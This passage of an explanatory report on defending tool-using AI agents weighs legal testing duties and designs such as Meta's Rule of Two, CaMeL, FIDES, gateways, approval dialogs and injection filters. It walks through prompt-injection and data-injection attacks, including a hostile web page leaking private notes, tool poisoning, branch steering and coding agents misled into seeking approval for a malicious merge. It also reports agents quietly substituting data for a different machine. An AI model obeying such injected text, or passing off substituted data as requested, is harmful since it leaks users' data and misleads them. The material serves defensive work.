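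A deployer that only uses someone else's system has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs. But the Act also treats a company as a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. A company that builds its hiring agent from a purchased model and several MCP servers therefore probably has the provider's duties for the whole agent.

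Responsibility is less clear when customers add servers later. A deployer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A change is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Connecting a server that reads strangers' web pages might well qualify. A vendor could reduce the uncertainty by specifying which servers its assessment covered.

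The Act also does little to help a provider get information from developers of free tools. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. But it exempts most components released under a free and open-source licence, which would include many MCP servers, so the provider has to investigate those servers itself.

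The main US state AI laws don't appear to impose a general duty to test combinations either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at developers of the most powerful models. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, imposes duties on deployers, but these concern discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring or lending. A 2025 Texas law encourages testing without requiring it, by offering a defence to companies that discover their own violations through testing, including red teaming.

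Data-protection law is often more relevant to an ordinary agent. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, including, as appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the safeguards work. New York's SHIELD Act lists regular testing of key controls among the reasonable safeguards for residents' private information. Neither law names agents or prescribes a particular test, but both apply to the system that handles the data, regardless of who wrote its parts or whether the AI is high-risk. If the supplier notes included personal data and the assistant leaked them, a regulator could ask the company how it had tested its safeguards, and separate test reports for the two servers would be a weak answer.

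## Can limits built into the design replace exhaustive testing?

Limits built into the design can replace some exhaustive testing. If ordinary code makes a harmful path impossible, testers don't have to try every wording of an attack that uses that path. For example, if the two-server assistant has no way to send data out, a hostile web page can't leak the user's notes, however the page is worded. But such limits cover only the paths that designers thought of, work only if the code is correct, and usually make the agent less useful.

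Many common safeguards don't make any path impossible. They only make an attack less likely to work.

| Limit | Effect on a leak of the notes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every tool that can send data out | Impossible | A complete list of exits |
| Fix the plan before any model reads the page | The page can't add a call | A plan with no call that the page could misuse |
| Block outgoing calls that contain text from the notes | Impossible through those calls | Correct labels on the data |
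| Ask the user before each call | Less likely | The user's attention and what the dialog shows |
| Filter hostile text | Less likely | Whether the filter recognises the attack |
| Train the model to ignore injected instructions | Less likely | How the model responds to new wordings |

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three-part condition into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

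- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's version, so the rule also covers an agent that can delete files but can't send them anywhere. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

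The two-server assistant has all three properties. However, Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair to another during a session if the switch goes only one way. The assistant could fetch the supplier's page first, and the host could disable `fetch` before the model reads `suppliers.txt`. The hostile text would still be in the context, but no tool could send the notes out. This works for the price comparison, which needs the page only once, but not for a task in which the notes determine which pages to fetch.

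Developers need only a list of tools to apply the rule. But Meta also accepts some fairly weak limits. Its example travel agent reads the web and has private data, yet complies with the rule because a person confirms each action and the agent visits only addresses from trusted sources. Ayush Paul found a way around a similar address limit in Anthropic's web-fetching tool. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm actions without checking them, and that the rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers.

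Meta also suggests that tools connected through MCP could declare which of the properties they have. This would help with honest servers, but a hostile server could make a false declaration.

### A plan that the web page can't change

With CaMeL, the design that Peters-Gill and colleagues extended to teams of agents, an agent can keep all three properties. For the price comparison, its planning model might write a program like this simplified one:

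```python
page = fetch(url="PRICE_PAGE_ADDRESS")
notes = read_file(path="suppliers.txt")
prices = ask_isolated_model("List each product, price and unit.", page)
summary = ask_isolated_model("Compare the prices with the notes.", prices, notes)
show_user(summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line. It stores the web page in the variable `page`, which the planning model never reads. The isolated model extracts the prices. If the page contains an instruction to send out the notes, the isolated model may follow it, but it has no tools and can only return text. The program has no second `fetch` call, so it doesn't send the notes.

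Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. It means the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. The guarantee holds however the page is worded, which no number of trial runs could establish.

The trusted information includes the tool descriptions, so tool poisoning could still put a harmful call into the program. Someone has to vet those descriptions separately.

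The plan may also contain a call that an attacker can misuse through the page. Suppose the user asks the assistant to search the supplier's site for the products in the notes. The program then has to build a web address from the notes, and the isolated model, if misled, could include the confidential discount in it. CaMeL's optional data policies address this. The interpreter records where each value came from, and a policy can block `fetch` if the address depends on private text.

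If the program contains a choice, the page can influence which branch runs. For example, a plan to order more stock if the price has fallen lets the supplier trigger an order by listing a false price. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, calls this "branch steering". It tries to reduce the problem by adding redundant checks, such as comparing a screenshot with the page's underlying structure.

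### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and specifies who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result.

| Data in the price comparison | Trusted? | Who may read it |
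|---|---|---|
| Supplier's web page | No | Anyone |
| `suppliers.txt` | Yes | The user and one colleague |
| Summary based on both | No | The user and one colleague |

Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. One rule permits a call with real consequences only if untrusted data didn't influence it. Another permits sending data only if every recipient may read it. In the attack on the two-server assistant, the code would block the `fetch` call because it would send the notes to the site's operator, who isn't an approved reader.

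These rules soon block a lot of legitimate work in a simple agent, because once the model has read a web page, its whole context is untrusted, and so is everything it writes afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.

The model can also ask an isolated model a question about the hidden text and receive only a yes or no. That answer can't contain a hostile instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it. The agent can then adjust its plan as it works, but the page also gains some influence over what the agent does. Ten yes-or-no answers, for example, have 1,024 possible combinations. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their experiments.

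Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against a plain agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes with the rules on, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspecting the runs. The study didn't count attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or revealing private data, so the zero doesn't mean that hostile text had no effect.

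The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying an agent has no list of the attacks it will face. FIDES doesn't stop indirect leaks, in which an outsider learns something from the agent's choice of calls or their order. Costa and colleagues consider a rule to prevent such leaks too restrictive, because it would essentially prohibit calls with visible effects after the agent has read private data.

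### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Averaged over AgentDojo's four task areas, the basic agent completed about 84% of harmless tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. FIDES's completion rate was therefore about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. Some of this loss was intentional, because many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under the same rules grew to 16%.

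The drop in task success under CaMeL also varies with the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured it on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator coordinates four specialised agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before receiving any data. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, which MCP servers don't have to publish.

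Results on more varied tasks are worse. Nearly all the defences that did almost perfectly on older benchmarks struggled on *AgentDyn* (2026), where tasks change as the agent works and some instructions in the environment are helpful. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack on AgentDyn but completed no tasks, and this held for every model tested.

That result may partly reflect how the researchers set up CaMeL, which, according to *AutoDojo*, needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because it couldn't faithfully reproduce the system's interpreter and policies. For agents that operate a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that larger closed models kept up to 57% of their original performance.

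*Environment Steering* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, for a system called Data Flow Control. With Qwen3 235B, the system completed 61% of AgentDyn's tasks, and no attacks succeeded. The nine other defences compared either completed few tasks or let many attacks through. When Data Flow Control blocks a call, it identifies the rule that the call broke, so the agent can try another way. This raised task success by 6.5%, while a generic message to retry didn't help. The system's own developers ran the comparison, using one model and one benchmark, so the result needs independent replication.

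*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks in which hostile text imitates trusted data instead of giving an instruction. For example, an email might appear to come from a different sender. In the price comparison, part of the web page could look like a reply from the file-reading server and contain false notes. The agent would still do what the user asked, but with the attacker's data. The researchers ran 108 such attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2.

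| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Random codes added to the names of data fields | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in its strict mode | 36.5% | 0% |

Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same agent without added defences, so a developer who tested only those might have concluded that the agent needed no further protection. Of the seven kinds of defence that Choi and colleagues compared, only strict data tracking stopped all the data attacks, and with it the agent completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks.

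### What a gateway can enforce

A gateway can apply the same rules to every agent in a company without changes to the agents themselves.

| Control | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved servers | Calls to unknown servers | Hostile text from an approved server |
| Pinned tool definitions | Descriptions that change after approval | New code behind an old description |
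| Narrow credentials | Actions beyond the task's needs | Misuse of permitted actions |
| Rules for calls | Forbidden tools or addresses | Private data sent to a permitted address |
| Logs | Nothing directly, but they help investigators | Calls that bypass the gateway |

Pinning relies on the hash check that Invariant Labs recommended. The design in InfoQ's article approves cosmetic changes automatically, but developers should be careful about what they count as cosmetic, since tool poisoning may require changing only a few words in a description.

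A gateway that checks incoming requests can't control what a server does next. InfoQ describes a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP server that let an attacker make the server send its access token to an outside address. Checking the caller's login wouldn't have prevented this, but a network rule limiting the server to a list of approved addresses could have kept the token from getting out.

Such a list is less useful for the two-server assistant because the supplier's site has to be on it, and in this attack the supplier's page is hostile. If the attacker can also see the site's incoming requests, the notes could reach the attacker through an approved address.

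OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Every call in the attack on the two-server assistant could therefore pass the gateway's checks.

The gateway can detect the attack if it tracks the whole sequence of calls. A rule could block `fetch` for the rest of a task once the agent has called `read_file`. This would stop the leak even if the model had encoded the notes, but it would also stop a harmless task that reads the notes and then fetches a page.

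Data labels allow a more precise rule, such as permitting `fetch` if the address came directly from the user's request. This requires a design like FIDES or CaMeL that keeps the notes away from the planning model, because in an ordinary agent, any address the model writes after reading the notes could contain information from them. Costa and colleagues say it would be straightforward to extend their system to check the full call history along with the labels.

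A network gateway is often the wrong place to track sequences, because it can't detect calls to local servers such as the file-reading one. Without protocol sessions, it also needs another way to group requests by task. The host already has this information.

### Approval by a person

A person who checks each action can stop a harmful call that no rule covers. The Coalition for Secure AI, Meta, and Costa and colleagues all warn that people may approve actions carelessly, but none measures how often this happens or how quickly attention declines as approval requests repeat.

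Users find it hard to check every prompt carefully when almost all of them are harmless. If a user gets 50 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, they would see a hostile one every 200 working days on average.

A careful reader can also approve an attack if the dialog is misleading. Choi and colleagues led coding agents to misread a forged record of earlier checks. The agents asked for approval before merging a malicious code change, but their explanation relied on the forged record, so the change looked safe. A developer could have caught the attack by reviewing the code independently, but the agent was meant to save them that work.

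An automated reviewer didn't help much in the same study. It allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the real cause in only one of those 14, and its explanations for the rest could have misled the person making the decision.

Approval would probably work better if the host asked less often and showed facts that didn't come from the model. For example, the host could use data labels to ask only when a call would break a rule. The user would then see that `fetch` was about to send text from `suppliers.txt` to the supplier's site, which is much easier to judge than the model's explanation of why the call is necessary.

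### Injection filters

An injection filter is usually a classifier that looks for signs of an attack in text before the agent's model reads it. Filters are easy to add to an existing agent, but attackers can reword their text to avoid detection. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, detected 326 of 935 ordinary injections (34.9%) and none of the 108 data attacks.

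Some filters block attacks but also block useful work. In *Environment Steering*'s comparison, two detectors kept attack success low, but the agent also completed few tasks. With Prompt Guard 2, attack success and task completion both stayed close to those of an agent with no defence.

Repeated attempts would defeat even a much better filter fairly often. If the filter catches 95% of hostile texts and each attempt is independent, at least one of 20 texts will get through 64% of the time. Filters can stop crude attacks with little effort, but developers still need to test what happens when a filter fails.

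### What still needs testing

With a hard limit, testers can check the limit itself instead of trying many attacks. In the earlier example of a company with ten servers, the six smallest risky combinations needed 1,800 runs. If the host blocks private data from leaving, testers could instead check the six pairs formed by the company's three private stores and two exits. For each pair, they could try to send the data directly, as a summary, and through another agent, for a total of 18 tests. One run of each may be enough if they script the model's replies and the limit is ordinary code.

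These tests are necessary because the code can fail to provide the design's guarantee. In the study by Choi and colleagues, CaMeL's normal mode let through 23.1% of the data attacks. A bug removed the labels when the isolated model extracted values, so the policies treated untrusted data as trusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss another known gap in CaMeL's interpreter. A program might set `order` to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the web page lists a low price. If the price is high, `order` stays "no" and can keep its trusted label, even though the page determined the result. Their version for teams of agents has the same gap.

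Labels can also be wrong from the start. `suppliers.txt` may count as trusted because it belongs to the user, but the user could have pasted an email from the supplier into it. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention upgrading a document to trusted after a filter finds no injection. If the filter missed one, that would weaken the hard limit too.

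Developers will probably add exceptions when strict rules stop an agent from doing useful work. In the FIDES experiments, for example, the policy permitted some Slack messages without links even after the agent had read untrusted text. Each exception creates a path that needs its own test.

None of these designs prevents ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a price per hundred units as a price per unit. A fixed plan can make some mistakes harder to catch. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The program could use that data without detecting the substitution. If the supplier's page listed only last year's prices, the program above could compare them with the notes and display the result as if the prices were current.
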